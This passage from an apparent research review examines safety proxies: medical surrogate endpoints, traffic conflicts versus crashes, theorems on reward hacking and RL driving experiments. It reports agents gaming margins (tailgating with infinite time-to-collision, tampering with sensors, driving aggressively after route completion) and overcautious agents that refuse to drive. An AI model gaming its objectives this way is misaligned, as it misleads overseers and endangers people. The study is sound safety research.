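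In the Institute of Medicine's *Perspectives on Biomarker and Surrogate Endpoint Evaluation* (2011), the statistician Thomas Fleming attributes the arrhythmia result to effects of the drugs outside the disease process, which correspond to the "other routes" in the diagram. He also describes a trial in patients with kidney failure that measured haematocrit, the share of blood volume made up of red cells. Within each arm of the trial, patients whose haematocrit was 10 points higher had a 30% lower risk of death. A high dose of the drug epogen raised haematocrit by almost 10 points, yet deaths rose by 30% compared with the standard dose.

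A surrogate can also miss a real benefit. Fleming describes a trial of gamma-interferon in children with an immune disorder, where the proposed surrogate was how well their cells killed bacteria. The drug cut serious infections by 70% without changing the surrogate. Similarly, a better braking system could prevent crashes without lengthening the gaps between vehicles.

*Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis* (Buyse, Saad and colleagues, 2022) quantifies the difference between the two kinds of validity. Among breast cancer patients who had drug treatment before surgery, those with no detectable tumour left at surgery relapsed or died at less than half the rate of those with some tumour left (a hazard ratio of 0.44). But across 12 trials with 11,955 patients, a treatment's effect on this surrogate explained only 3% of the variation in its effect on relapse or death. In eight trials of treatment after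 surgery for one type of breast cancer, the effect on another surrogate, disease-free survival, explained 85% of the variation in the effect on overall survival.

Even good surrogates can become less reliable. In advanced colorectal cancer, the corresponding figure for survival without tumour growth was 98% across 10 trials, but 46% in a later analysis of 22 trials. Buyse and colleagues suggest that such links may weaken as more treatments become available for patients whose tumours have started to grow again.

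The equivalent test for driving agents would compare many changes to training to see whether those that widen margins most also reduce crashes most. Before-and-after studies of road changes do something similar for junctions. For agents, this requires a crash count for every version, which the margin was supposed to make unnecessary. Fleming remarks that surrogates tend to work best when they are very close to the true outcome, which is also when they are least needed. A time to collision (TTC) of 0.1 s would predict crashes very well, but it would be almost as rare as a crash.

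### When traffic conflicts track crashes

Davis and colleagues give a causal model of when conflicts can be used in place of crashes. Background conditions, such as speeds, gaps and reaction times, and an evasive action, such as braking at a certain rate, together determine whether a crash occurs. They assume that stronger evasive action never causes a crash that weaker action would have avoided. Each situation then has a minimum action that prevents a crash, and the size of that minimum measures how severe the situation is.

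A close encounter, in this model, is an event without a crash in which the next weaker action would have led to one. For situations of a given severity:

crashes = close encounters × P(action too weak) / P(action just strong enough)

The total is the sum of these over all severities, plus the crashes that no action could have prevented. The crash-to-conflict ratio therefore depends on how road users respond. Close encounters are a valid basis for comparing two versions of an agent if, at each level of severity, both versions respond the same way and face the same number of unavoidable crashes.

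Suppose an agent meets 1,000 situations that require braking of at least 6 m/s². It brakes too weakly in 1% of them, causing 10 crashes, just hard enough in 50%, causing 500 close encounters, and harder in the rest. A new version meets only 500 such situations, but a penalty for uncomfortable braking has made it hesitate. It brakes too weakly in 4% of them, causing 20 crashes, and just hard enough in 40%, causing 200 close encounters. Close encounters have fallen by 60% while crashes have doubled.

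Davis and colleagues reconstructed encounters on Interstate 94 from video, and their measurements show why severity matters. Two drivers each braked within about 0.1 m/s² of the minimum needed to avoid a collision, but that minimum was 1.9 m/s² for one and 5.2 m/s² for the other. Judging by how hard drivers braked in surprise tests, the first driver's situation had almost no chance of a crash and the second's had a 14% chance.

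The assumption about stronger action can fail, for instance when a driver swerves out of a harmless situation into oncoming traffic. *New Traffic Conflict Measure Based on a Potential Outcome Model* (2019) puts drivers who crash only because they took evasive action in a separate category. It also argues that researchers cannot fully observe the background conditions in field studies. They can in a simulator, so a designer could replay each encounter with weaker braking and check whether it was close in this sense.

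### Theorems on optimising a proxy

In reinforcement learning, a proxy is a reward that stands in for the true one. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) call a proxy hackable if it ranks some pair of policies in the opposite order from the true reward. They assume finitely many states and actions, and rewards that depend only on the current step. They prove that if the agent can choose any policy, including ones that act partly at random, a proxy is unhackable in only two cases. Either it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or one of the two rewards rates all policies the same.

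A simplified version of their argument uses mixtures. In this invented example, policies A, B and C rank in the same order by short gaps as by crashes.

| Policy | Short gaps per 1,000 trips | Crashes per million trips |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 |
| B | 20 | 8 |
| C | 100 | 10 |
| A on half of trips, C on the other half | 50 | 5 |

The mixture has more short gaps than B but fewer crashes, so the two measures now rank these policies differently. To rule out such disagreements, the proxy would have to space the policies in the same proportions as the true reward. The theorem still holds if the agent is limited to policies that score almost perfectly on the proxy, or to policies that are almost deterministic. Potential-based shaping preserves the proportions because it shifts every policy's total by the same constant, but a proximity penalty generally does not preserve them.

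Skalse and colleagues stress that calling a proxy hackable means only that it and the true reward rank some pair of policies in opposite orders, and that this disagreement may never come up in training. If the agent chooses from a finite set of policies, an unhackable proxy always exists that is not equivalent to the true reward and does not rate all policies equally, but a given margin cost may not be such a proxy.

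Karwowski, Bai and colleagues explain in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) why optimising a proxy often helps at first and then does harm. They describe each policy by how often it takes each action in each state. In a finite problem, the possible policies then fill a shape with flat sides, and each reward corresponds to a direction. If the directions of the proxy and the true reward are less than 90 degrees apart, moving in the proxy's direction inside the shape increases both. When training reaches a side, it has to turn and move along that side, and the new direction can reduce the true reward.

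For example, suppose a driving agent can lengthen the gap ahead by slowing early or by braking abruptly, and can do each to a degree between 0 and 1. The margin score is early slowing plus half of abrupt braking. True safety is early slowing minus half of abrupt braking, because abrupt braking endangers the cars behind. Training on the margin score starts with both at 0 and raises early slowing twice as fast as abrupt braking. When early slowing reaches its maximum of 1, abrupt braking is at 0.5 and safety is 0.75. Further training can increase only abrupt braking, so the margin score keeps rising while safety falls, reaching 0.5 when abrupt braking reaches 1.

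Karwowski and colleagues tested 30,400 combinations of small simulated environments, randomly drawn rewards and other settings, and found such a drop in 19.3%. They also proved that a designer who knows an upper limit on the angle between the two rewards can stop training before any drop. This stopping rule worked in every test, but it gave up an average of 10% to 44% of the reward, depending on the environment. If the assumed limit is too small, the rule may offer no protection. The designer can estimate the angle by measuring the true reward directly, but when the true reward concerns crashes, this again means waiting for crashes.

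In *Correlated Proxies* (2024), Laidlaw and colleagues use a less demanding definition. They start from a base policy, such as the agent's current driving, and require the proxy to be correlated with the true reward under that policy. Hacking occurs if optimising the proxy produces a policy with less true reward than the base policy. For a correlation of ρ, a short calculation gives a lower bound:

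gain in true reward ≥ ρ × (gain in proxy reward) − √(1 − ρ²) × D

The gains in proxy and true reward are both in standard deviations under the base policy. D measures how far the new policy's behaviour has moved from the base policy's, and is the square root of the chi-squared divergence between them. If the proxy and true reward have a correlation of 0.9 and the proxy gain is 1, the true reward must improve when D is 1.5 but may fall when D is 3.

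For rare harms the correlation is far lower. In the junction example, even if both crashes happen on trips with a short gap, the correlation between short gaps and crashes across trips is only about 0.01, because 19,998 short gaps end harmlessly. At that correlation, D is always at least as large as the proxy gain, so the bound cannot guarantee an improvement. The margin may still work as a target, but its correlation with crashes is not enough to prove it.

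*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) builds on this definition. It uses feedback to correct a proxy and proves that, under its assumptions, the best policy for the corrected reward is no worse than the base policy. This guarantee is useful only if the base policy is already safe enough.

All of these results concern a proxy that the agent maximises. In a constrained Markov decision process (CMDP), the agent only has to keep the margin cost under a limit, so it has no incentive to widen margins further. Skalse and colleagues list constrained learning among the possible alternatives to maximising a reward. But the agent still maximises its main reward, such as a reward for short journeys, among the policies that meet the limit. If a policy that games the margin is faster than a safe one, training will tend to find it.

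### Tailgating with an infinite time to collision

Time-to-collision (TTC) is infinite when two cars travel at the same speed, however close they are. If one car follows another at 30 m/s with a gap of 5 m, a penalty for a TTC under 2 s stays at zero, even though the cars can crash if the front one brakes hard. The following distance in Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) covers this case.

The leader now brakes at 6 m/s², and the follower brakes equally hard 1 s later. During that second the leader loses 6 m/s and the gap shrinks by 6 × 1²/2 = 3 m. From then on both cars slow at the same rate, so the follower keeps closing at 6 m/s and the remaining 2 m gap disappears in a third of a second. They collide at a relative speed of about 6 m/s, 1.3 s after the leader began to brake.

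TTC does not fall below 2 s until 0.38 s after the leader starts braking. Even an agent that responded at that instant would still hit the leader, at about 2.3 m/s, if it braked no harder than the leader. Davis and colleagues use a rear-end model from earlier work by Brill, in which two cars that travel at the same speed and brake equally hard collide whenever the following time is shorter than the follower's reaction time. Here the following time is 5/30 = 0.17 s and the reaction time is 1 s, so the follower would have needed a gap of at least 30 m.

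### Ways of gaming margins and outcomes

An agent games a specification when it meets the letter of it without making the harm less likely. This requires no intent, because training favours whatever scores well. For example, an agent can tailgate and still satisfy a time-to-collision (TTC) rule, because TTC doesn't flag a short gap between vehicles moving at the same speed. Adding a minimum following distance would prevent this, but it wouldn't cover a cyclist crossing from the side.

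An agent can also stay just above the threshold. Suppose 1 in 10,000 encounters under 2 s ends in a crash, compared with 1 in 20,000 between 2.0 and 2.2 s. An agent that replaces its 20,000 encounters under 2 s with 60,000 between 2.0 and 2.2 s reduces its violations to zero but raises its expected crashes from two to three. A penalty that tapers off above 2 s would still apply to these encounters.

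An agent can keep its own margins wide by shifting risk to others. It might brake abruptly to protect the gap ahead, which puts the car behind at risk, or force a cyclist to swerve. Scoring the margins of everyone nearby helps, provided the sensors can track them.

The simplest way for an agent to avoid short margins is to refuse to act. A car that never leaves the garage has no short margins, but this games the metric if its passengers then make the same trip by a more dangerous route. A car that stops in a live traffic lane may have good margins by its own measurements while creating a hazard for everyone else.

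An agent may also change the measurement. It could follow so closely that its sensor loses track of the vehicle ahead, or add easy trips to lower its average penalty. Skalse and colleagues treat tampering with sensors or with the stored reward as a special case of reward hacking. They note that a reward could in principle forbid tampering if the state included its effects, but a designer would have to anticipate those effects.

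Outcome constraints have weaknesses too. The most basic is that a dangerous agent can meet them by luck. Suppose a developer trains 20 versions of an agent, each of which crashes once in 100,000 trips on average, and tests each on 100,000 trips. About seven will have no crashes by chance. Any of those seven would look like a safe choice, although all 20 are equally dangerous. Margins can help, since frequent close calls would reveal that a clean record was lucky.

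Harm can also go unrecorded. If the specification counts only impacts that set off a crash sensor, an agent can knock over a pedestrian at low speed without penalty. Training may then favour low-speed collisions over long waits.

Finally, harm may come after the episode ends. An agent that parks just beyond a blind bend completes its trip without a crash, and another driver hits the parked car ten minutes later. Extending the episode would include this crash, but the designer has to decide how long to extend it, and a longer episode makes it harder to tell which of the agent's choices caused the harm.

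## Training experiments that compare proximity costs with harm-only costs

Researchers can test whether a proximity cost makes an agent safer than a harm-only cost by training the same agent with each and counting the harm. He, Zhao and Liu (2023) did this in *AutoCost* with a simulated robot and several kinds of cost. Later studies have tried related comparisons with simulated cars.

### The robot task and the zero cost limit

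He and colleagues used Safety Gym, a 2019 benchmark in which a robot moves around a floor with obstacles. In its basic task, the robot earns reward for getting closer to a goal and a bonus for reaching it, after which the goal moves elsewhere. Some obstacles are solid pillars, and touching one incurs a cost of 1. Others are hazards, circles on the floor that the robot can drive through. The cost of entering a hazard equals the robot's depth inside it in metres, so a robot 0.1 m inside the edge incurs a cost of 0.1 at that step.

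The "harm" in most of these experiments is a stand-in for real harm, because driving through a hazard damages nothing. It is more like crossing a safety line than crashing. Only the pillar tests involve contact with an object.

The researchers trained policies with two algorithms for constrained Markov decision processes (CMDPs). Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO) changes the policy in small steps, each of which improves reward as much as possible while keeping the predicted cost within the limit. PPO-Lagrangian subtracts a weighted cost from the reward and raises the weight while the average cost is above the limit. Both had a cost limit of zero. Since the benchmark's cost is never negative, only a robot that never enters a hazard can meet that limit.

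Both algorithms brought the average cost per episode down to about 0.5 when that was the limit, but neither reached zero when the limit was zero, even after training had levelled off. He and colleagues attribute this partly to sparse costs, since the robot gets no signal until it is already in violation. As the robot improves, fewer episodes contain a violation to learn from, which is the same shortage that theory predicts for rare crashes.

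The experiments also included negative cost limits, which no policy can meet. With these limits, CPO optimized only the cost. It came close to zero violations with a limit of −0.1 and reached zero with a limit of −1, but lost much of its reward. The negative limits made little difference to PPO-Lagrangian.

### Costs for approaching a hazard

He and colleagues then replaced the benchmark's cost with one on every approach:

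cost = max(previous distance − current distance, 0)

The distance is measured to the nearest hazard. CPO quickly stopped violating but lost much of its reward, while PPO-Lagrangian ended with close to zero violations and a satisfactory reward. One likely reason is that CPO is designed to enforce the cost limit at every update, whereas PPO-Lagrangian weighs the cost against the reward. A zero limit on this cost forbids any approach to a hazard, even from far away, and a robot can hardly cross a floor full of hazards without approaching one.

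A cruder version assigned a cost of 1 to every step that did not take the robot further away. CPO again reached zero and PPO-Lagrangian came close, but both earned far less reward.

In another version, the cost could go negative when the robot moved away from a hazard, and neither algorithm eliminated violations. As with the chemical spill described earlier, the negative cost of moving away cancels the positive cost of approaching, so a robot can drive through a hazard and still meet the cost limit of zero.

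### A cost found by search

AutoCost, the paper's method, automatically searches for an additional cost. Each candidate is a neural network with 41 parameters that takes the robot's obstacle readings and outputs a nonnegative cost. In each generation, the researchers added each of 50 candidates separately to the benchmark's cost and trained both algorithms with the result. They kept the 10% of candidates with the fewest violations and altered them at random to produce the next generation. When more than 10% reached zero violations, they kept those with the highest reward.

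No candidate in the first generation reached zero, but later ones did. The table compares the best of these with the hand-designed costs.

| Cost | CPO | PPO-Lagrangian |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark's cost alone | Violations remain | Violations remain |
| Every approach | Zero violations, large loss of reward | Near zero, satisfactory reward |
| Signed change in distance | Violations remain | Violations remain |
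| Hand-set margin, three times as wide | Zero violations, much less reward than the searched cost | Same as CPO |
| Searched cost plus benchmark's cost | Zero violations, some loss of reward | Zero violations, some loss of reward |
| Searched cost alone | Far fewer violations than with the benchmark's cost, but not zero | Same as CPO |

A map of the searched cost shows that it is highest just outside a hazard, so the search had found a margin. A hand-set margin can also eliminate violations if it is wide enough, but the searched one left the robot more room to work. The search gained this advantage by counting violations in 100 trained agents per generation. This is practical in a simulator, but nobody could tune a car's margins this way with real crashes.

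The last two rows favour mixing margin and harm costs, though He and colleagues offer a less general explanation. The search tested every candidate together with the benchmark's cost, so it did not select for candidates that worked alone.

The combined cost never fell to its limit of zero, although the benchmark's part of it did. The networks use a sigmoid function, whose output is always above zero, so no policy could have met the limit. PPO-Lagrangian would therefore keep raising the weight on safety, even during periods without violations. Some of the improvement may come from this rising weight rather than from where the cost places its margin.

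The searched cost also worked on tasks and obstacles that the search had not used, including pillars, and on a wheeled robot. On a four-legged robot, only PPO-Lagrangian reached zero violations, because CPO never learned to do the task. Each comparison used five random seeds. A limited number of episodes can miss rare violations. After 1,000 episodes without a violation, for example, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 in 1,000.

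### Learning which states are dangerous

Setting the margin by hand requires knowing where the hazards are and how far the robot is from them. In the earlier *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear* (2016), Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues instead trained a second network to recognise danger from experience.

One aim of training with proximity costs is to keep agents from forgetting that catastrophes are bad. A deep Q-network (DQN), a standard learning agent, trains on a store of recent experience. Once it avoids catastrophes, examples of them drop out of the store, and the network can forget that they are bad and return to the same mistake. A larger penalty does not help, because it disappears from the store along with the examples.

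Their method, intrinsic fear, works as follows:

1. After each catastrophe, the method labels the last few states before it as dangerous and the earlier ones as safe. It keeps both sets permanently.
2. A "fear model" learns to predict the probability that a state is dangerous, using equal numbers of examples from each set.
3. Each time the agent enters a state, it receives a penalty of that probability multiplied by a fixed factor λ.

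This is a proximity cost measured in probability. It needs no distance readings, but the agent has to experience some catastrophes first.

In the Adventure Seeker test, the agent earns more the higher it climbs on a hill and dies if it goes over the edge. The ordinary DQN learned to stop in time, but with further training it came to always walk towards the edge. With intrinsic fear, every agent stopped dying within 14 runs. Lipton and colleagues also showed the DQN its past catastrophes more often, without the fear penalty, but it did not improve. In this experiment, at least, the benefit came from penalising the states before the harm, not just from showing the agent past harm more often.

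The results also depended on how early the penalty started. In a task where a cart balances a pole, the researchers first labelled only the last 5 states before a failure as dangerous. Some agents then survived for millions of steps while others failed repeatedly. In the bad runs, the fear model gave a warning only in the last 5 moves, when the pole was already certain to fall, so the researchers extended the range to 20 states. The 5-state margin has the same weakness as a reachability value that turns negative only when no action can prevent the harm.

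Lipton and colleagues got mixed results on three Atari games, where they counted each lost life as a catastrophe. All three agents earned more reward with intrinsic fear, and the Asteroids agent also lost fewer lives. The Seaquest agent lost lives about as often as before, and the researchers suggest that it may have learned to trade lives for points.

They also proved a limit on how much reward the penalty can cost. Suppose the reward per step is between 0 and 1, and the best policy spends at most a fraction ε of its steps in dangerous states. Then:

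average reward with fear ≥ best average reward − λ × ε

The proof starts from the best policy for the original reward. The fear penalty lowers this policy's reward by at most λ × ε per step. The best policy for the penalised reward must score at least as high on that reward as the first policy does, and removing the penalty cannot lower its score.

With the Atari setting of λ = 0.5 and 1% of steps in danger, the loss is at most 0.005 per step. Adventure Seeker used λ = 40, so the same 1% allows a loss of 0.4, and at 2.5% the bound equals the full range of the reward and guarantees nothing. The bound is also weaker where good behaviour involves staying close to hazards, as in heavy traffic. It does not limit the number of catastrophes, so it is compatible with the Seaquest result.

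### The case for a simpler reward

Adding more terms to a reward can make an agent harder to train. Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues (2025), in *CaRL*, compared two rewards for a car in the CARLA driving simulator. The older one, from an agent called Roach, adds up terms for speed, position and heading, each compared with what a rule-based driver would do. The new one is mainly progress along the route:

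reward = route completed in this step × soft penalty factors − terminal penalty

The whole route is worth 100 points. A collision ends the episode, so the car earns nothing for the rest of the route, and it also loses 1 point. Milder faults, such as speeding, multiply the reward for progress by a factor below 1.

The driving score in the table is the percentage of the route completed, reduced for each infraction. The mini-batch is the number of examples the algorithm averages in each update.

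| Mini-batch | Roach reward | CaRL reward |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | 34 | 21 |
| 1,024 | 2 | 38 |

With small batches, the detailed reward gave the better result. With large batches, the Roach agent got stuck in a policy of not driving on many routes, since a stationary car still scores well on position and heading. Jaeger and colleagues suggest that averaging over more examples smooths learning and makes it easier for the agent to get stuck this way. Large batches matter because they let developers train on many simulators at once.

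CaRL kept a margin penalty based on time to collision (TTC), so this result does not show that a harm-only reward is better. At each step, its software projects every road user forward for 1 second at constant speed. If the car's outline would overlap with another's, the software halves the reward for progress for the next 500 steps, or 50 seconds in CARLA. A car that would have covered 10% of its route in that time loses 5 points. CaRL also penalises driving away from the centre of the lane. The experiment is evidence against rewarding a car for imitating a rule-based driver, but it did not compare CaRL with and without the TTC penalty.

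The researchers then trained CaRL on 300 million examples with a mini-batch of 16,384, and its driving score reached 64. Roach scored 22 with its published settings. The benchmark's rate of collisions with vehicles was 0.36 for CaRL and 2.42 for Roach. The reward was not the only difference, since CaRL also had 30 times as much training data and could see 78 m ahead instead of 30 m. In a separate comparison on less data, the collision rate fell from 1.41 to 0.91 when the researchers both widened the view and stopped showing the car a preset lane to follow outside junctions, which let it choose where to change lanes. They made these changes at once, so the comparison doesn't separate their effects. A rule-based planner, PDM-Lite, still did best, with a score of 73 and a collision rate of 0.18, though it drove more slowly and had information about the test scenarios that a real car would lack.

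### A better time-to-collision score without fewer crashes

Jaeger and colleagues also tested CaRL in nuPlan, a simulator based on recordings of real traffic. The simulator's score is zero if the car causes a collision, and otherwise is mainly an average of progress, TTC, keeping to the speed limit and comfort, weighted 5:5:4:2. They trained a second version of CaRL with a reward that adds up these four terms using the same weights.

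| Traffic | Version | Overall score | TTC score | No-collision score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded | Original | 91.25 | 92.04 | 97.36 |
| Recorded | Tuned to the score | 93.87 | 93.47 | 97.23 |
| Simulated | Original | 90.60 | 92.31 | 97.05 |
| Simulated | Tuned to the score | 93.12 | 93.29 | 97.09 |

The tuned version has a better TTC score but about the same collision score. Over the 1,118 test scenes, the TTC gain is equivalent to 11 to 16 scenes, while the change in collisions is equivalent to fewer than two. The tuned version also had twice as much training and different weights for progress, speed and comfort, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the TTC term. It does show that the surrogate improved measurably while collisions barely changed.

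*Uniformly Safe RL with Objective Suppression for Multi-Constraint Safety-Critical Applications* (Zhou, Booher and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar pattern. On driving data from thousands of real miles, its method reduced harsh braking by 38% compared with an existing method, but improved the collision rate by only 2%. Someone who judged the method by harsh braking alone would have greatly overestimated its effect on collisions.

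### Recent driving experiments

In the emergency-avoidance study by Jiang and colleagues, a car on a slippery road has to steer around a stationary obstacle and return to its lane. One version of the agent had a cost based on a learned reachability value, which is positive when the car is heading for a state it cannot safely escape. Another version had a cost that depended only on the present moment and was almost zero until the car touched the obstacle or became unstable. The study therefore comes close to comparing a forward-looking cost with a harm-only cost.

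Neither version hit the obstacle in any reported run, but the reachability version completed the whole manoeuvre in 100% of runs and the other in 70%. These figures come from ten random seeds. If each seed counts as one run, there were three failures, and all three would fall in the same version by chance about one time in five.

Jiang and colleagues also tested the reachability version on a real car at about 15 m/s. It steered more gently than a conventional planner, with a lower peak yaw rate and a peak steering angle of 5° instead of 11°. They scored safety by the same margins they had used to build the cost. The two planners differed in design as well as in their treatment of safety, so the test does not isolate the effect of the reachability cost.

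Tomashevskiy (2026), in *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning*, did measure a large effect on crashes, but with a filter on a finished agent instead of a training cost. The filter starts each trip with a budget for proximity costs and spreads what is left over the remaining steps:

allowed cost now = (budget left ÷ steps left) × traffic factor

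With a budget of 3 left for 60 steps, the allowance is 0.05 per step, and the traffic factor lowers it when traffic is dense or changing quickly. If the agent proposes an action whose cost exceeds the allowance, the filter substitutes a safer one. Across four simulated driving tasks, the average collision rate fell from 8.2% to 0.7%.

The average minimum distance to other vehicles or road edges also fell in all four tasks, for example from 13.9 to 11.5 on the highway, which would suggest that the filter made driving more dangerous. Tomashevskiy's explanation is that the filter permits close passes when the action is still acceptable and intervenes when it is not. A separate measure of proximity risk fell along with the collisions. Two measures of nearness to harm can therefore give opposite results for the same agent, and here the crash count was needed to tell which was right.

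Other studies define safety costs more broadly or treat shorter gaps as a benefit. In *Human-aligned Safe Reinforcement Learning for Highway On-Ramp Merging in Dense Traffic*, Li, Yuan and colleagues (2025) base the cost on predicted collisions and include running out of ramp before merging, so waiting is not automatically safe. They report fewer safety violations in simulation, without slower traffic. The cost limit depends on how cautious the user wants the car to be.

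In *Deep reinforcement learning-based longitudinal control strategy for automated vehicles at signalised intersections*, Kumar, Mishra and colleagues (2025) trained cars that follow others more closely than human drivers do, which they count as greater efficiency. The cars also handled the dangerous scenarios in the tests. Time-to-collision (TTC) does not reflect a short gap between cars moving at equal speeds, so a TTC term alone would not discourage close following. *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* lists a reward for keeping a minimum time gap, which would discourage it.

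### Excess caution and lost progress

Agents can become too cautious with either kind of cost. *DriveMind* (2025) compared agents trained with different rewards. Two received only a penalty of 1 for a collision, and one of them learned to barely move, which is the best policy under that reward. Another agent was rewarded for smooth forward driving and given large safety penalties. It drove, but often too conservatively.

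Penalties on actual violations can also greatly reduce an agent's progress. Zhou and colleagues penalised collisions and lane departures in a set of CARLA driving scenarios. Compared with simple penalties in the reward, their method reduced collisions from 0.55 to 0.078, but it also reduced the task reward from 159 to 83. Excess caution alone therefore does not show that a designer should have penalised harm instead of nearness. A fairer comparison would count crashes among agents that make equal progress.

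*Zero-Human Demonstration End-to-end Autonomous Driving with Trajectory Scorer* (2025) used the NAVSIM benchmark, whose score combines collisions, time to collision (TTC), progress and other measures. An agent trained only on the safety measures scored 98.6 out of 100 for avoiding collisions, but it made poor progress and scored 72.0 overall. Adding progress to the reward raised the overall score to 82.4, and adding comfort raised it to 85.3.

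The weights help to explain the first figure. *Vault* (2026) gives the original NAVSIM formula:

score = no collision × on the road × (5 × progress + 5 × TTC + 2 × comfort) / 12

A car that makes no progress but gets full marks for everything else scores 7/12, or 58%. So does a car that gets no marks for time to collision (TTC) but full marks for everything else. In the newer version, which adds more terms, both scores rise to 11/16, or 69%.

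### Gaming in trained agents

Jaeger and colleagues found that a car can exploit time-to-collision (TTC) rewards by not driving. When they added terms for TTC, speed and comfort to the reward for progress, a stationary car received the maximum score on all three. In preliminary tests in CARLA, adding these terms made the agent worse. The same reward worked in nuPlan because the car starts each scene at the human driver's speed, and because recorded traffic may run into a car that stops. The nuPlan score also includes a separate check that the car makes progress.

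With the Roach reward, some agents learned to wait at a green light until it turned red again. The car gets reward for having the right speed, which at a red light is zero, and lights in CARLA stay red longer than they stay green. Many agents later stopped doing this, but still slowed down as they approached a green light.

Agents also gamed harm-only penalties. In nuPlan, a car that had completed its route could earn no more reward, so it lost none by crashing. Jaeger and colleagues found that agents drove aggressively for short-term progress and put less weight on avoiding collisions. They fixed this with a small bonus for every step without a terminal failure. Zhou and colleagues tested an existing method on a simulated four-legged robot with separate penalties for hitting obstacles and for collapsing. When the penalty for collapsing was too low, the method tended to make the robot collapse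 in front of obstacles instead of hitting them.

More driving agents now train directly on scores that include TTC, which creates more opportunity for such gaming. *MTDrive* (2026) describes an agent that receives written feedback on its collision, TTC and road-boundary violations and revises its path. *RAPiD* (2026) trains a critic, a network that rates possible paths, on a score with an extra penalty for getting too close to the vehicle ahead. The car also uses this critic to choose its path while driving.

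One protection is to limit the reward for a good margin. *Beyond Policy Support* (2026) multiplies the reward for progress by a time-to-collision (TTC) factor between 0.1 and 1, and adds further penalties when TTC is nearly critical. A stationary car gains nothing from an excellent TTC because its progress reward is zero. CaRL's original reward has the same property. The drawback is that, unless a separate penalty applies, a short margin also has little effect on the reward when the car is hardly moving forward, for instance when it edges into a crossing cyclist's path.

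### Sensors and other road users

These results depend on how the simulator models sensing and traffic. CaRL receives the true positions and speeds of everything within its field of view, so its TTC penalty is always computed from correct data. A real car may detect a pedestrian late or measure a distance wrongly. A policy that stays just outside a margin in simulation could therefore cross it regularly with ordinary sensor errors. Training with simulated errors would help only if they resemble the real ones.

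Other road users are harder to reproduce. In nuPlan's recorded traffic, the other vehicles follow their original paths whatever the agent does. If the agent brakes suddenly, the car behind may drive into it when a human driver would have slowed down. If the agent cuts in, no driver is alarmed or swerves. The leading vehicle in Kumar and colleagues' experiment also follows a fixed path, so the training cannot show how other drivers would respond to being followed more closely.

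The choice of traffic can change the crash count even when the driving stays the same. Jaeger and colleagues replayed the paths of the original human drivers in nuPlan. With recorded traffic, the paths scored 98.8 out of 100 for avoiding collisions. With simulated vehicles that react to others, the same paths scored 85.6, and the time-to-collision (TTC) score fell from 94.3 to 79.8. The drivers had responded to the real traffic, and their recorded paths could not adjust to different vehicles. An agent's margin can also look misleadingly safe or dangerous if the simulated drivers around it do not behave like the people it will meet on the road.

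## Comparing conflict counts with crash counts at the same roads

Crash counts from a simulator are only as realistic as its simulated drivers. On real roads, researchers can count traffic conflicts and crashes at the same junctions and check whether conflicts predict crashes. Most of these studies test only predictive validity, because nobody at the junctions was trying to lower the conflict count. A few compare a road before and after engineers changed it, which comes closer to testing validity under intervention.

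### From brake lights to seconds

The first formal method came from General Motors. Perkins and Harris (1967), in *Traffic conflict characteristics*, defined more than twenty types of conflict and identified each by an evasive action, such as braking or swerving. Roadside observers watched for brake lights and lane changes. Two people needed ten hours to collect 2.5 hours of data on each of a junction's two main approaches.

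Brake lights are easy to see and leave little to the observer's judgement, but they also come on in routine braking. Zegeer and Deen, in *Traffic Conflicts as a Diagnostic Tool in Highway Safety*, sorted more than 5,700 conflicts from four Kentucky junctions with traffic signals. Congestion and queues accounted for 53% of them, and drivers slowing for a vehicle turning ahead for another 27%. Only about 1% involved a car turning left across oncoming traffic.

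Other researchers therefore graded conflicts by severity. Swedish researchers first called a conflict serious if the road users came within a metre of each other. Hayward objected that distance alone ignores speed and the angle of approach, and the Swedish researchers changed to the 1.5 s limit on time to collision (TTC) described earlier. By 1983 they were also testing a limit that varied with speed, which their current manual uses.

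### Agreement between observers

In the summer of 1983, eight national teams counted conflicts side by side at the three Malmö junctions mentioned earlier. In 47.5 hours of observation, the teams recorded 973 different events as conflicts, but four or more teams agreed on only 111 of them. According to Grayson and colleagues, the Swedish team recorded 93 conflicts and the British team 387. Some teams included minor events that they would normally leave out of a safety assessment, so the established methods probably differ less than these totals do.

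The teams largely agreed on the severity of events that several of them had recorded, but they differed more over which events were conflicts. Their shared severity ratings correlated more strongly with minimum TTC than with any other measurement, although the correlation was only −0.46. Every event they rated as severe had a short TTC, but they also gave mild ratings to some events with a short TTC. Observers rated conflicts with pedestrians as more severe than conflicts between cars, even when they were instructed to judge by time alone.

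Despite their different totals, all the teams recorded the most conflicts at the junction with the most crashes, about 10 a year. Seven of the eight teams recorded more conflicts at the first junction than at the third, but the police recorded fewer crashes at the first (4.2 a year) than at the third (7.0 a year). Most of the crashes between cars at the third junction were rear-end crashes, whereas the teams had identified left turns as its main hazard. The German team said that the agreed observation area left out most rear-end conflicts. These crash numbers are small, so the reversed order could be partly due to chance.

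Observers who use the same method agree better. Zegeer and Deen had pairs of observers count conflicts in the same traffic over 15-minute periods, and the paired counts correlated at 0.86 and 0.87 at two junctions. Part of that agreement arises because some periods were busier than others. Counts at one junction ranged from 5 to 36 mainly for this reason, so two observers who noticed different events could still have reported similar totals.

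An automated car measures its own margins, so it does not depend on roadside observers. But its designer still has to choose a definition of a conflict, and the Malmö teams' definitions were one reason their totals differed by a factor of four.

### Correlations with crash counts

In *Traffic Conflict Analysis, a Road Safety Research Technique*, Oppe (1977) reviewed the first decade of comparisons between conflicts and crashes and concluded that they had no substantial relation overall. In Perkins and Harris's own data, the correlation between all conflicts and crashes was 0.48, so conflicts explained 23% of the variation in crashes. A study of 392 American junctions found a correlation of 0.46. In another study, which covered 922 locations, several types of conflict and traffic volume together explained less than 30% of the variation.

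Studies of serious conflicts found stronger correlations with crashes. In Britain, Spicer graded conflicts from precautionary braking up to serious collision. The correlation between serious conflicts and crashes was 0.80, and the rank correlation, which compares only their order, was 0.93. But these figures come from six measurements at a single junction. With so few points, a correlation of 0.80 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about zero to 0.98.

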